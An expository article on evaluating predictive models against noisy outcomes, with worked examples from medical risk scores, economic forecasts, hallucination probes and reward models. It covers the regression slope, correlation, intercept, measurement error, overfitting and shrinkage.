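# Checking Learned Predictors Against Noisy Outcomes: Regression Slope and Correlation

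## Background: predictions, true outcomes and measured outcomes

People check a predictive model by comparing its predictions with what happened, mainly using two statistics. The slope from regressing outcomes on predictions shows whether the predictions vary too much or too little, and the correlation shows how closely they track the outcomes. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, and errors in the recorded outcomes affect the two differently.

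In a class of 53 students, each student guessed their own score on a midterm exam. On a plot with guesses on the horizontal axis and actual scores on the vertical axis, perfect guesses fall on the 45-degree line. The students' points tended to fall below it because they scored lower than they had guessed. The regression line through the points also had a slope of only about 0.6, so students whose guesses were 20 points apart had actual scores only about 12 points apart, on average. Predictions that vary too much in this way are over-dispersed. Lowering every guess by the same amount would have corrected the general optimism but not the over-dispersion.

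### Slope and correlation

Write p for a prediction, the number that a model (or a student) gives for a case before anyone knows the outcome, and y for the measured outcome, the recorded value that serves to check it. The variance of the predictions, Var(p), is the average squared distance of a prediction from the mean prediction. Its square root is the standard deviation, SD(p), which is in the same units as the predictions themselves. For the covariance, Cov(y,p), take each case's outcome and prediction, measure how far each lies from its own mean, multiply the two distances, and average the products over all the cases. The result is positive when high predictions tend to go with high outcomes. Its size depends on the units, and dividing by both standard deviations removes them:

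correlation = Cov(y,p) / (SD(y) × SD(p))

The correlation always lies between −1 and 1.

The least-squares line, a + b × p, is the straight line that makes the average squared vertical gap between the points and the line as small as possible. To find its slope, measure both variables from their means. The average squared gap is then Var(y) − 2b × Cov(y,p) + b² × Var(p), and setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

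slope = Cov(y,p) / Var(p)

The line passes through the point where both variables take their mean values, and this fixes the intercept a. Comparing the formula for the slope with the one for the correlation shows how they are related:

slope = correlation × SD(y) / SD(p)

So the exam's slope of 0.6 doesn't determine the correlation. For example, with the same slope, the correlation would be 0.9 if the guesses had a standard deviation of 15 points and the scores had one of 10. It would be 0.4 if the guesses had a standard deviation of 10 points and the scores had one of 15.

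The direction of the regression also matters, because regressing the predictions on the outcomes divides the same covariance by Var(y), which generally gives a different slope. In *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969) regressed outcomes on predictions because forecasts are predictors by definition and are available first. They brought the check to economic forecasting, testing whether the line had an intercept of zero and a slope of one. They printed slopes for nine series of business forecasts, covering GNP, consumption, investment and industrial production in the years around 1953–63. All nine slopes were below one, and most were above 0.9. The lowest, for spending on plant and equipment, was 0.605.

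The statistician David Cox had already proposed a counterpart for yes-or-no outcomes in 1958. It is a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the predicted probability, log(p/(1 − p)), and its coefficient is the logistic slope. Medical researchers usually call this the "calibration slope", but Cox did not use the word calibration and described the slope as a measure of "spread" (Stevens and Poppe, 2020, *Validation of clinical prediction models*).

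Animal breeders use the same regression to check estimates of an animal's genetic merit. Legarra and Reverter (2018), in *Semi-parametric estimates of population accuracy and bias of predictions of breeding values*, draw on a proof by the geneticist Charles Henderson that the covariance between true and estimated merit equals the variance of the estimates, even when breeders have been selecting among the animals. This equality makes the regression slope one. It holds only if the statistical model is right, and in practice the model may be wrong. After dairy breeders first chose young bulls by DNA-based predictions, they found from offspring data that the bulls with high estimates were worse than predicted.

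### Why the check needs new cases

A slope of one means little if it comes from the data used to fit the model. Least-squares regression leaves errors that are uncorrelated with its predictions, so on the fitting data Cov(y,p) equals Var(p) and the slope is exactly one. This is true even if the model is badly overfitted, meaning that it fits chance patterns in the sample that will not recur. Ordinary logistic regression gives a logistic slope of one on its fitting data for a similar reason. Both methods also make the average prediction match the average outcome, though Stevens and Poppe warn that other procedures, such as neural networks, may not do this. Testing a model therefore requires a validation set, which contains only cases that were not used to build it.

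Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and internal validation of a risk prediction model*, show how large the difference can be. They modelled the risk of lymphedema, a chronic swelling of the arm, after breast cancer surgery. Only 27 of their 234 patients developed it. On all 234 patients, the logistic slope was 1.000. Correcting for overfitting with 1,000 bootstrap resamples, which are samples drawn with replacement from the same patients, lowered the slope to 0.711. The chance that the model ranked a patient who developed lymphedema above one who did not barely changed, from 0.964 to 0.954.

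A bootstrap correction still relies on the old patients, and it can be wrong. Abhishek, Grainge and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-stratified monitoring for sulfasalazine toxicity*, predicted which patients would have abnormal blood tests and stop taking sulfasalazine, an anti-inflammatory drug. Their bootstrap, on 8,936 patients, suggested that the predictions varied too much, so they multiplied the model's coefficients by 0.84. This is shrinkage, which pulls estimates towards an average to offset their noise. In a separate cohort of 5,203 patients, the slope (in a version for the time until an event) was 1.19, so the predictions now seemed to vary too little. Without the shrinkage, it would have been about 1.19 × 0.84, or 1.00. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.19 runs from 0.96 to 1.43, so the shrinkage may still have been right.

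### True and measured outcomes

New cases solve the problem of overfitting, but the record of what happened to them may itself be wrong. Write t for the true outcome, the quantity that one actually wants to predict, and e for the measurement error. Then

y = t + e

What counts as the true outcome depends on the purpose. The 53 students were guessing their scores, so the recorded score is the true outcome. A teacher who wanted to predict how well the students knew the subject would have to treat the same score as a noisy measurement, since different questions or a better night's sleep would have changed it. In test theory, a student's true score is the average they would get over endless repetitions of the exam, which nobody observes. Breeders never observe an animal's true genetic merit either. The economic outcomes that Mincer and Zarnowitz used were also only the first annual estimates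 that the agencies published.

The simplest kind of measurement error is independent noise, which averages zero and is unrelated to both the prediction and the true outcome. In that case Var(y) = Var(t) + Var(e), and the reliability of the measurement is the share of its variance that comes from the true outcome:

reliability = Var(t) / Var(y)

Gelman, Hill and Vehtari, in *Regression and Other Stories*, simulate 1,000 students whose true ability and exam noise each have a standard deviation of 10 points. Ability contributes 100 of the scores' total variance of 200, so the reliability is one half. Researchers can't observe ability in real students, so they estimate reliability by measuring the same thing more than once. Two exams with independent noise have only ability in common, so the covariance of their scores is 100. Each exam's scores have a variance of 200, so the correlation between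 the two exams is also one half.

The running example from here on has the same reliability but simpler numbers. The true outcome has a mean of zero and a variance of 1. It is the sum of the prediction, with a variance of 0.36, and a remainder that the model does not predict, with a variance of 0.64. Because the remainder is unrelated to the prediction, Cov(t,p) is just the variance of the prediction, 0.36. The slope against the true outcome is therefore 0.36/0.36 = 1, so the predictions have the right spread. The correlation is 0.36/(1 × 0.6) = 0.6, which matches the exam's slope of 0.6 only by coincidence. Noisy measurements in this example add independent noise with a variance of 1 to the true outcome.

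| Quantity | Exact measurement | Noisy measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the true outcome, Var(t) | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of the predictions, Var(p) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Covariance of the two, Cov(t,p) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Variance of the noise, Var(e) | 0 | 1 |
| Variance of the measured outcome, Var(y) | 1 | 2 |
| Reliability | 1 | 0.5 |

Noise of this kind lowers the correlation with the measured outcome but does not change the slope. The model predicts neither the noise nor the remainder, so they are easy to confuse. The remainder is part of the true outcome, and a better model might predict some of it. Measuring better or more often reduces the noise, which exists only in the measured outcome.

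### Risk predictors, probes and reward models

Three kinds of learned predictor raise these problems in practice. Risk predictors give the probability of an event, such as a seizure or a death, and users check the predictions against records of whether the event occurred. Some events are much easier to record than others. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* compares diagnoses in a hospital's electronic records with a check by hand. The two agreed for every death, but for only 58% of seizures and 42% of ventricular arrhythmias (dangerous disturbances of the heart's rhythm). Some events had no witness, which made the diagnosis uncertain, and some diagnoses were old ones that had stayed on the chart. Even a careful definition can leave room for error. Fan and colleagues counted a patient as having lymphedema if the arm's volume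 had grown by at least 10% from baseline. They calculated the volume from tape measurements, so a small measurement error near the threshold could wrongly count a patient as having lymphedema.

A probe is a small classifier whose input is a larger model's internal activations, the numbers that model computes on the way to its output. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag names, dates and citations that a language model had made up. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the probe converts a weighted sum of the activations into a probability that the token belongs to a fabricated item. The true outcome is whether the item really is fabricated. The measured outcome is a label from another language model, which searched the web for evidence. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in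 a sample of 50. The researchers also planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling system caught 80.6% of these errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

Labels are more accurate when there is a reference answer to compare with. *Knowing Before Saying (2025)* is about using a model's activations to predict whether its step-by-step reasoning will succeed. A language model graded the answers in that study, and human annotators agreed with it on 91% to 95% of the test items, depending on the dataset.

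Reward models score responses as people would, and developers use the scores to train language models. The true outcome is less obvious here. Often the only data are comparisons in which an annotator preferred one response to another. *Preference learning in shades of gray (2026)* points out that such a comparison reduces a judgment with many dimensions to a single choice and carries no information about how good either response is in absolute terms. People also disagree about which response is better. *Omni-Reward (2025)*, a benchmark for reward models, gave its annotators explicit written criteria and still removed 15% of the samples because the annotators could not reach a consensus. It reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Removing disputed samples makes the labels cleaner, but a reward model in use will have to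 score disputed cases too.

One could define the true outcome as the average rating that a large pool of people would give, and treat each person's deviation from it as noise. The equation y = t + e then still holds. But *Diffusion Reward Models (2026)* reports that repeated human ratings often form separate clusters rather than scattering narrowly around a mean. If half the raters give a response 1 out of 5 and the other half give it 5, the average is 3, which none of them chose.

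## The slope: are predictions spread too widely or too narrowly?

### Why calibrated predictions have a slope of one

Predictions are calibrated if the average outcome among cases with the same prediction equals that prediction. When a calibrated model predicts an exam score of 70 for a large group of students, their scores average 70, although many individual scores may be far from it. With E for an average and a vertical bar for "among cases with", the condition is

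E[y | p] = p

Averaging both sides over all the cases gives E[y] = E[p], so the mean outcome equals the mean prediction. Now take the product y × p. Among cases that share a prediction, p is a constant, so the product averages p × E[y | p], which is p². Averaging again over all the cases gives E[yp] = E[p²]. A covariance is the average product minus the product of the averages, so

Cov(y,p) = E[yp] − E[y] × E[p] = E[p²] − E[p]² = Var(p)

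and the slope, Cov(y,p)/Var(p), is one. Nothing in this argument requires the predictions to be accurate. A weak model that gives nearly everyone the same prediction can be calibrated, and its slope is then one as well.

Mincer and Zarnowitz state the condition in terms of the forecaster's error, y − p. The covariance of the error with the prediction is Cov(y,p) − Var(p), which is zero exactly when the slope is one. If the slope is below one, this covariance is negative. Apart from any general optimism or pessimism, high predictions are then too high and low ones too low, so the predictions are over-dispersed. If the slope is above one, high predictions are too low and low ones too high, so the predictions are under-dispersed.

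A calibrated model always has a slope of one, but so do some miscalibrated models. Suppose that a model predicts 10, 20 and 30 equally often, and that the outcomes in the three groups average 15, 10 and 35. The regression line has a slope of one and an intercept of zero, yet the outcomes average 5 above the first prediction, 10 below the second and 5 above the third. A straight line misses these errors because they change direction twice. *X-CAL* (2021), a paper on models that predict the time until an event, makes the same point with hypothetical curves that no well-calibrated model could produce but whose best-fitting line has a slope of one and an intercept of zero.

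The slope does not detect a constant error in the predictions. Stevens and Poppe took an equation that predicts the difference between a patient's blood pressure in the clinic and at home. Its slope in a validation set was 1.015. They then added 30 mm Hg to every prediction. The altered equation overestimated the difference for every patient, by between 4 and 60 mm Hg, but the slope was still 1.015. The error would have shown up in the intercept, but 17 of the 33 medical papers that Stevens and Poppe reviewed used the slope as their only measure of calibration.

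### What the wrong spread costs

Multiplying every prediction by a constant c multiplies the covariance by c and the variance of the predictions by c², so the slope is divided by c. If c is positive, the correlation does not change, because the covariance and SD(p) are both multiplied by c. In the running example, doubling the predictions gives a slope of 0.72/1.44 = 0.5, and halving them gives 0.18/0.09 = 2. The correlation is 0.6 in both cases.

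| Predictor | Var(p) | Cov(t,p) | Slope | Correlation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Doubled | 1.44 | 0.72 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| Halved | 0.09 | 0.18 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.73 |
| Always the mean | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined | 1.00 |

The last column follows from a short calculation. If the predictions are right on average, their mean squared error is the variance of y − p. Write b for the slope, so that Cov(y,p) = b × Var(p). Then

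mean squared error = Var(y) − 2 × Cov(y,p) + Var(p) = Var(y) + (1 − 2b) × Var(p)

The best straight-line correction multiplies each prediction's distance from the mean by b. The error that remains after this correction is Var(y) − b² × Var(p). Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the squared error that comes from the wrong slope alone:

added squared error = (1 − b)² × Var(p)

For the doubled predictor this is 0.25 × 1.44 = 0.36. The part of the outcome that no version of the model predicts adds 0.64, for a total of 1.00. Always guessing the mean would do equally well, even though the doubled predictions rank the cases exactly as the original ones do. Halving the predictions adds only 0.09, a quarter of what doubling them adds.

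Always guessing the mean gives a squared error of Var(y). By the first formula, predictions do worse than that whenever b is below 0.5, however high their correlation with the outcome. The students' guesses had a slope of about 0.6, so even without their general optimism, they would have been only modestly more accurate than guessing the class average for everyone.

In Mincer and Zarnowitz's data, one set of forecasts of the annual change in US consumer spending had a slope of 0.501, almost exactly at the threshold. The forecasts had a correlation of about 0.66 with the actual changes, so they contained real information. But their standard deviation was $6.5 billion, against $4.9 billion for the actual changes. Once adjusted for being too low on average, they were about as accurate as predicting the average change every year.

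A given slope adds more to the squared error when the predictions vary more compared with the other errors. Mincer and Zarnowitz split the mean squared error into a part from the average error, a part from the slope and a residual, and described the slope's part as "rather negligible" overall. For one set of GNP forecasts, though, it was 55% of the total, with a slope of 0.925. GNP grew so much over the period that the predictions had a standard deviation of $82 billion, while the typical error was about $8 billion. A set of industrial production forecasts had a slightly lower slope, 0.912, but the slope accounted for only 17% of the squared error.

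### The logistic slope

For yes-or-no outcomes, the logistic slope serves the same purpose on the log-odds scale. If the predictions are calibrated, the actual log-odds among cases with prediction p are log(p/(1 − p)), so the regression has an intercept of zero and a logistic slope of one.

When the intercept is zero, the actual odds are the predicted odds raised to the power of the logistic slope. A prediction of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. With a logistic slope of 0.5, the actual odds are the square root of 9, or 3 to 1, so the event happens 75% of the time. When the prediction is 10%, it happens 25% of the time. With a logistic slope of 2, a prediction of 90% corresponds to actual odds of 81 to 1, or almost 99%. The slope therefore measures spread. Cox wrote that probabilities with a slope above one "do not vary enough" and those with a slope below one "vary too much". Stevens and Poppe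 would like medical researchers to return to this reading and drop the name "calibration slope".

The formula for added squared error applies to the ordinary slope but not to the logistic slope. It holds even when the ordinary slope comes from regressing a yes-or-no outcome (coded 0 or 1) on the predicted probability.

### What makes the slope too low or too high

Overfitting is the most familiar cause of a slope below one. A fitted model's prediction for a new case has two parts: what the model would predict if its coefficients were exactly right, and a contribution from the errors in those coefficients. These errors have nothing to do with what happens to new cases, so on average they add to the variance of the predictions but not to their covariance with the outcomes:

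slope ≈ variance from the correct coefficients / (that variance + variance from coefficient errors)

A mailing list user fitted a model to 100 simulated cases, tested it on another 100, and found a slope above one instead of below it. In *Overfitting/Calibration plots (Statistics question)*, the statistician Frank Harrell (2010) repeated the simulation 100 times. The outcome was the sum of two predictors, each with a variance of 1, and random variation with a variance of 4. The model also included four useless predictors. The average slope on the new cases was 0.887, and leaving out the useless predictors raised it to 0.960. The formula above gives nearly the same values. The correct coefficients contribute a variance of 2, and estimating six coefficients from 100 cases adds about 4 × 6/100 = 0.24, so the slope should be about 2/2.24, or 0.89. With two coefficients it should be about 2/2.08,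 or 0.96. The user's result was due to chance, because a single slope from 100 new cases can easily be above one even when the average slope is below one.

For logistic models, Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025), in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, describe a standard approximation:

logistic slope on new cases ≈ 1 − k/χ²

Here k is the number of coefficients for the predictors, and χ² is the likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures how much the predictors improve the fit to the development data. A useless predictor raises χ² by about one on average, so a model made entirely of useless predictors has an expected slope near zero. Researchers often plan for a slope of 0.9, which requires a χ² of ten times k. The approximation overestimates the slope for strong models. If a model ranks a patient who has the event above one who does not 90% of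 the time, the sample may have to be twice as large as the formula gives.

A sample large enough to give a good slope on average can still produce many models with poor slopes. Pavlou and colleagues simulated models with four predictors and chose a sample size that gave a median slope of 0.9. At that size, 54% of the fitted models had a slope between 0.85 and 1.15. Raising that share to 80% required a sample 2.7 times larger.

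The amount of shrinkage needed to correct overfitting has to be estimated from the same limited data. In the simulations by Pavlou and colleagues, multiplying all the coefficients by a bootstrap estimate of the slope, as in the sulfasalazine study, brought the median slope close to one but made the slopes vary more from sample to sample. With six predictors, the chance of a slope between 0.85 and 1.15 rose only from 60% to 65%.

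The bootstrap can also systematically shrink coefficients too little. In *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model*, Park and Lee (2026) analyse models in which the number of predictors grows in proportion to the number of patients. The usual method tests each refitted model on the entire original sample, but a bootstrap resample contains about 63% of the distinct patients, so the model has already been fitted to most of its test cases. In the extreme case where the predictors carry no information, the true slope on new patients is zero, but the bootstrap estimate is close to one half when there are few predictors per patient. Park and Lee prove that with weak signals, multiplying the coefficients by the bootstrap slope still leaves a slope below one. The sulfasalazine model may instead have been shrunk too much.

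Too much shrinkage produces a slope above one, as does a model too simple to separate the cases. *Towards reliable predictive analytics* (2023) compares several gradient boosting machines, which add up many small decision trees. One was overfitted and had a slope below one. Another was underfitted and had a slope above one, with all its predictions between 0.1 and 0.3. Ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients by penalising large ones, can shrink some coefficients too far. In *Think before you shrink* (2023), this happened to the coefficient of body mass index in samples of 50 cases, because body mass index was a strong predictor that shared one penalty with many weaker ones.

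Choosing the penalty from the data does not reliably solve this. *To tune or not to tune* (2021) reports that, in simulations of ridge logistic regression on small or sparse datasets, the penalties chosen by tuning were negatively correlated with the best ones. The datasets that needed the most shrinkage tended to get the least. The same procedure can therefore spread predictions too widely in one study and too narrowly in another.

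A model that was not overfitted can still have a slope below one in a new population. *How to develop, externally validate, and update multinomial prediction models* (2023), a guide to models with more than two possible outcomes, warns that the slope may fall because the new patients differ from those in the development data.

### Why good predictions vary less than outcomes

It may seem that well-spread predictions should vary as much as the outcomes do. They should not, unless they are perfect. An outcome is the sum of the prediction and the error, y = p + (y − p). When the slope is one, these two parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

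Var(y) = Var(p) + Var(y − p)

When the slope is one, any error makes Var(p) smaller than Var(y). The formula that links the slope to the correlation then shows that SD(p)/SD(y) equals the correlation, which is 0.6 in the running example.

As a result, even a calibrated model under-predicts high outcomes and over-predicts low ones. Suppose the variables in the running example are normally distributed. Cases with a prediction of 1.2 have true outcomes that average 1.2, as calibration requires. But cases with a true outcome of 2 have predictions that average only 0.72, because most of them reached 2 partly through a high remainder, which the model cannot predict. Stretching the predictions to match the extreme outcomes would make them too extreme for the other cases.

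Mincer and Zarnowitz applied this reasoning to the familiar complaint that economic forecasters underestimate change. Forecasts of change with a slope of one must vary less than the actual changes, so some underestimation is consistent with good forecasting. In their own data, forecasters underestimated 43 of 64 increases in GNP. But the predicted changes varied more than the actual ones in six of the nine sets of forecasts that Mincer and Zarnowitz examined closely, so lower variation was not the main explanation. They concluded that the forecasters had mostly been too cautious about average growth.

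### Which variable goes on which axis

The figure of 0.72 comes from the reverse regression, of predictions on outcomes, which divides the covariance by Var(y). For a calibrated predictor the covariance equals Var(p), so

reverse slope = Var(p)/Var(y) = correlation²

In the running example, the reverse slope is 0.36, so an outcome of 2 goes with an average prediction of 0.36 × 2 = 0.72. With noisy measurements, Var(y) is 2 instead of 1, and the reverse slope falls to 0.18 although the predictions have not changed. Whether or not the predictor is calibrated, the product of the two slopes is the squared correlation, so both slopes can equal one only if every point lies exactly on a line.

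Researchers have nonetheless run the regression in both directions to check models against the 45-degree line. Piñeiro, Perelman and colleagues (2008) reviewed the ecology literature in *How to evaluate models* and found no consensus on which direction to use. Some researchers thought the choice made no difference, probably because the squared correlation is the same either way. Piñeiro and colleagues argue that outcomes belong on the vertical axis and predictions on the horizontal one. They show that the reverse regression adds a "spurious effect" to the slope and intercept. In an example from the literature, the choice could change the conclusion about the model.

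Correndo, Hefley and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting linear regression to test agreement in continuous predicted-observed datasets*, examine a third option for agricultural models, a symmetric line that does not depend on which variable goes on which axis. With predictions on the vertical axis, its slope is SD(p)/SD(y), with the sign of the correlation. The motivation, according to *Continuous predictions*, a software guide that draws on their work, is that ordinary regression treats the variable on the horizontal axis as free of error. Outcomes measured in the field contain errors, and according to the guide, treating predictions as error-free is equally hard to justify.

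In the guide's simulated example, the conclusion about spread depends on which slope is used. Regressing predictions on outcomes gives a slope of 0.721, and the symmetric slope is 0.851. Together they imply a correlation of about 0.848 and a slope of about 0.997 for outcomes on predictions. By that last measure the spread is almost perfect. The other two slopes are below one only because the predictions are imperfect, even though 0.721 looks like serious under-dispersion.

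Which line is right depends on what "error" means. A prediction can be wrong about the outcome even though we know exactly what number the model gave. Regressing outcomes on predictions requires only that we know that number. It treats the gap between prediction and outcome as vertical scatter, and it tolerates measurement error in the outcome as long as that error is unrelated to the prediction. (Noise in the predictions themselves, for example from a badly measured input, is a separate matter.) The reverse regression requires outcomes without measurement error, and even then its slope describes how the average prediction changes with the outcome, which is unknown when the model is used.

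The symmetric line suits a different problem, which is checking whether the scales of two instruments agree when both measure the same quantity with independent noise. If the instruments are equally reliable, the ratio of their standard deviations gives the right slope, while either regression gives one that is too low. But predictions and outcomes are rarely like two such instruments. Warton and co-authors (2006), in a review of line-fitting methods in biology, distinguish measurement error from "equation error", the scatter that remains because the variables are not perfectly related, and warn that the two have quite different implications for the choice of line. In the running example with exact measurement, all the scatter is equation error. The predictions are calibrated, yet the symmetric slope is 0.6. Raising it to one would mean dividing every prediction by 0.6, which would increase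 the mean squared error from 0.64 to 0.80.

The symmetric slope also ignores how well predictions match outcomes, apart from the sign of the correlation. Randomly shuffling the predictions among the cases would leave the slope's size unchanged. Piñeiro and colleagues therefore have the stronger argument when the goal is to judge whether a model's predictions have the right spread.

The direction of the regression can change which fitting method looks best. *Think before you shrink* regresses predictions on what it treats as the true values, and by this test ordinary least squares does better than ridge regression. But errors in the coefficients do not lower the average slope in this direction, so least squares can have a slope close to one while its predictions are over-dispersed in the usual sense.

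### When a reverse slope of one is worth having

Some researchers want the reverse slope to be one because they will use the predictions in place of unmeasured outcomes to study how those outcomes relate to another variable, rather than to assess individual cases. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, give the example of "brain age", which researchers predict from other measurements and then compare with a further variable. If that variable is related to the predictions only through the true outcome, regressing the predictions on the variable gives the true coefficient multiplied by the reverse slope. In the running example, a true coefficient of 1 would appear as 0.36.

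Lee and Chen propose fitting the model by least squares under two constraints: the reverse slope must be one, and the mean prediction must equal the mean outcome. In effect, this divides the distance of each least-squares prediction from the mean by the squared correlation. The usual slope, of outcomes on predictions, then falls from one to the squared correlation, so the method makes the predictions over-dispersed on purpose. The formula for added squared error gives the price:

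mean squared error = Var(y) × (1/correlation² − 1)

For the running example this is 1.78, compared with 0.64 for the original predictions and 1.00 for always guessing the mean.

Lee and Chen's simulations agree closely with this formula. They varied the sample size, the number of predictors and the amount of noise, and repeated each of eight settings 500 times. The reverse slope of ordinary least squares ranged from 0.335 to 0.837. The constraint raised it to one in every setting, but increased the mean squared error by very different amounts. With two predictors, the error rose from about 0.25 to 0.37 when there was little noise, and from 0.99 to 3.01 when there was more. The outcome's variance in the noisier setting was 1.5, so the constrained predictions had twice the squared error of always guessing the mean.

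That may be acceptable if the only goal is an unbiased estimate of a relationship across many cases, because individual errors can average out. Lee and Chen's second simulation shows the limits of this defence. The true coefficient was 0.5, but ordinary least squares gave average estimates between 0.002 and 0.013, which suggests that the predictors carried almost no information about the outcome. The constrained method gave average estimates between 0.26 and 0.66. But because rescaling can't add information that the predictions lack, its individual estimates had standard deviations between 0.62 and 3.29, so a single study could easily have found a large effect in the wrong direction.

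*Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, 2025) addresses the same problem in maps of household wealth in Africa. The model behind the maps predicts wealth from satellite images, and it overestimates wealth in poor places and underestimates it in rich ones. If researchers use such a map to evaluate an aid programme, the estimated effect is too small because it is multiplied by the reverse slope. One correction the paper tests is to estimate the reverse slope and intercept on survey data that the model has not seen, then subtract the intercept from each prediction and divide the result by the slope. An alternative, prediction-powered inference, measures true wealth for some of the households in the new study and subtracts the model's average error. This works even if the errors don't follow a straight line,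 but the surveys cost millions of dollars.

Dividing by the reverse slope is valid only if the programme affects the predictions through wealth alone. A programme that paid for metal roofs might violate this assumption by changing the satellite images far more than it changed people's wealth. If the assumption holds, researchers can divide the final estimate of the effect and leave the predictions unchanged, so the map remains calibrated for anyone who wants to know how wealthy a particular place is.

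The correction also depends on accurate measurements of the outcome. In the running example, the predictions contain 0.36 of any true effect. A researcher who estimated the reverse slope from the noisy outcomes would get 0.18, and dividing by 0.18 instead of 0.36 would make the effect look twice as large as it is.

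## What correlation, the intercept and the calibration curve add

Predictions can be almost useless even when their spread is exactly right, and they can track the outcome closely but be badly wrong. The table compares four predictors of a true outcome with variance 1. All four are right on average, and there is no measurement error.

| Predictor | SD(p) | Correlation | Slope | Mean squared error |
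|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Exaggerated | 2 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.40 |
| Weak | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Weak and exaggerated | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.80 |

The exaggerated predictor has the same correlation as the good one, but its errors are larger than those of the weak predictor, which is barely more accurate than always guessing the mean. Rescaling the exaggerated predictions, by multiplying each one's distance from the mean by 0.45, makes them as accurate as the good predictor's. Rescaling can't help the weak predictor, because its slope is already one.

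The mean squared error has three parts, which Mincer and Zarnowitz estimated for their economic forecasts. With b for the slope,

mean squared error = (mean outcome − mean prediction)² + (1 − b)² × Var(p) + (1 − correlation²) × Var(y)

For the exaggerated predictor, these are 0, 1.21 and 0.19. Adding a constant to every prediction can remove the average error, and rescaling can remove the part that comes from the slope. The part that depends on the correlation remains unless someone finds a better model or corrects the predictions with a curve instead of a straight line.

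The correlation doesn't show a constant error or a wrong scale, because neither changes it. For yes-or-no outcomes, medical researchers usually report the c-statistic instead. This is the chance that the model ranks a case with the event above one without it, so it depends only on the order of the predictions. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of ADNEX, which predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its c-statistic was 0.91 in 894 women, and dividing every probability by 100 would not change that. But a common rule is to perform advanced surgery when the predicted risk is at least 10%, and after the division no woman would reach that threshold.

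### How the range of cases matters

Correlation also depends on which cases are in the validation set. Suppose that a researcher drops cases with very high or very low predictions from the running example until Var(p) has halved, from 0.36 to 0.18. The average outcome at each remaining prediction is the same as before, so the slope is still one. The part of the outcome that the model does not predict still has a variance of 0.64, which gives the outcome a total variance of 0.82. The correlation is now

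√(0.18/0.82) ≈ 0.47

instead of 0.6. The model has not become worse for any of the remaining cases, and its mean squared error is still 0.64. Doubling Var(p) to 0.72 by including more extreme cases would raise the correlation to 0.73. A university that admits only applicants with high predicted grades may therefore find that the predictions correlate weakly with the grades of the students it admitted, even if they would have worked well for all applicants.

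Selecting cases by their outcomes, by contrast, lowers the slope as well as the correlation. If the variables are normally distributed and the researcher drops cases with extreme outcomes until the variance of the outcome has halved, the correlation again falls to 0.47, and the slope falls to 0.61. The predictions then look over-dispersed, although they haven't changed. The correlation alone doesn't show which kind of selection took place.

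### The intercept

The intercept seems the obvious way to detect a constant error, but it has two versions. In an ordinary regression,

intercept = mean outcome − slope × mean prediction

If a class's guesses and exam scores both average 80 and the slope is 0.6, the intercept is 80 − 0.6 × 80 = 32, even though the students were neither optimistic nor pessimistic on average. The 32 is the expected score of a student who guesses zero, which no student did. The intercept measures the average error only if the slope is fixed at one. It then equals the mean outcome minus the mean prediction, which is zero for this class.

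The same applies to yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose a model's predictions are around 2%, and a prediction of exactly 2% is correct, but the logistic slope is 0.9. Fitting the intercept together with the slope then gives an intercept of about −0.39, as if the actual odds were only 68% of the predicted odds. *ITU-DESC* (2026) tests a dementia risk score with mean predicted risks of about 1% to 2%, and therefore reports only the intercept with the slope fixed at one. This intercept is zero exactly when the mean predicted risk equals the share of people who develop dementia. It is positive when the model underestimates risk and negative when the model overestimates it.

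### Does the slope measure calibration?

Besides the blood-pressure equation, whose slope did not reveal a constant error, Stevens and Poppe looked at 12 studies of deep vein thrombosis (blood clots in the deep veins). An earlier team had developed a model on 11 of the studies and tested it on the one left out, repeating this until each study had been left out once. Across the 12 validations, the slope's correlation with the c-statistic was 0.95, but its correlation with the ratio of expected to observed events, which measures average error, was only 0.016, and its correlation with the intercept was −0.059.

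The formula slope = correlation × SD(y)/SD(p) helps to explain the 0.95. Any two of the 12 models shared ten of their 11 development studies, so their coefficients were probably similar. If SD(y)/SD(p) also varies little from study to study, the slope is roughly proportional to the correlation. The formula is exact only for the ordinary slope, but the logistic slope and the c-statistic behave similarly. Both also increase if, by chance, unusually many high-risk patients in a study have clots.

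This close relationship won't always hold. If the 12 studies had differed only in the range of patients they included, the c-statistic would have varied while the slope stayed about the same. The 0.95 therefore suggests that, apart from chance, the predictors were more strongly related to thrombosis in some studies than in others. The slope can also vary on its own when researchers compare different models on the same patients, since doubling the predicted log-odds halves the logistic slope and leaves the c-statistic unchanged. The figures near zero are imprecise. With only 12 validations, a 95% confidence interval for the 0.016 runs from about −0.56 to 0.58.

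Of the 33 medical papers that Stevens and Poppe reviewed, 25 explicitly treated the slope as a measure of calibration. One treated it as a measure of discrimination, the ability to separate cases with the event from cases without it. Only nine also reported the intercept, and six used some other measure of average error. Stevens and Poppe suggest replacing the name "calibration slope" with "the Cox slope" or "Cox's measure of spread", though they concede that the old name is deeply embedded. Their most important recommendation is never to report the slope or the intercept alone.

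By contrast, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues keep the name in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* and treat the slope and intercept together as a test of "weak" calibration. The two positions overlap, though, because a later paper from the same group, *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019), also describes the slope as evaluating the spread of the predicted risks.

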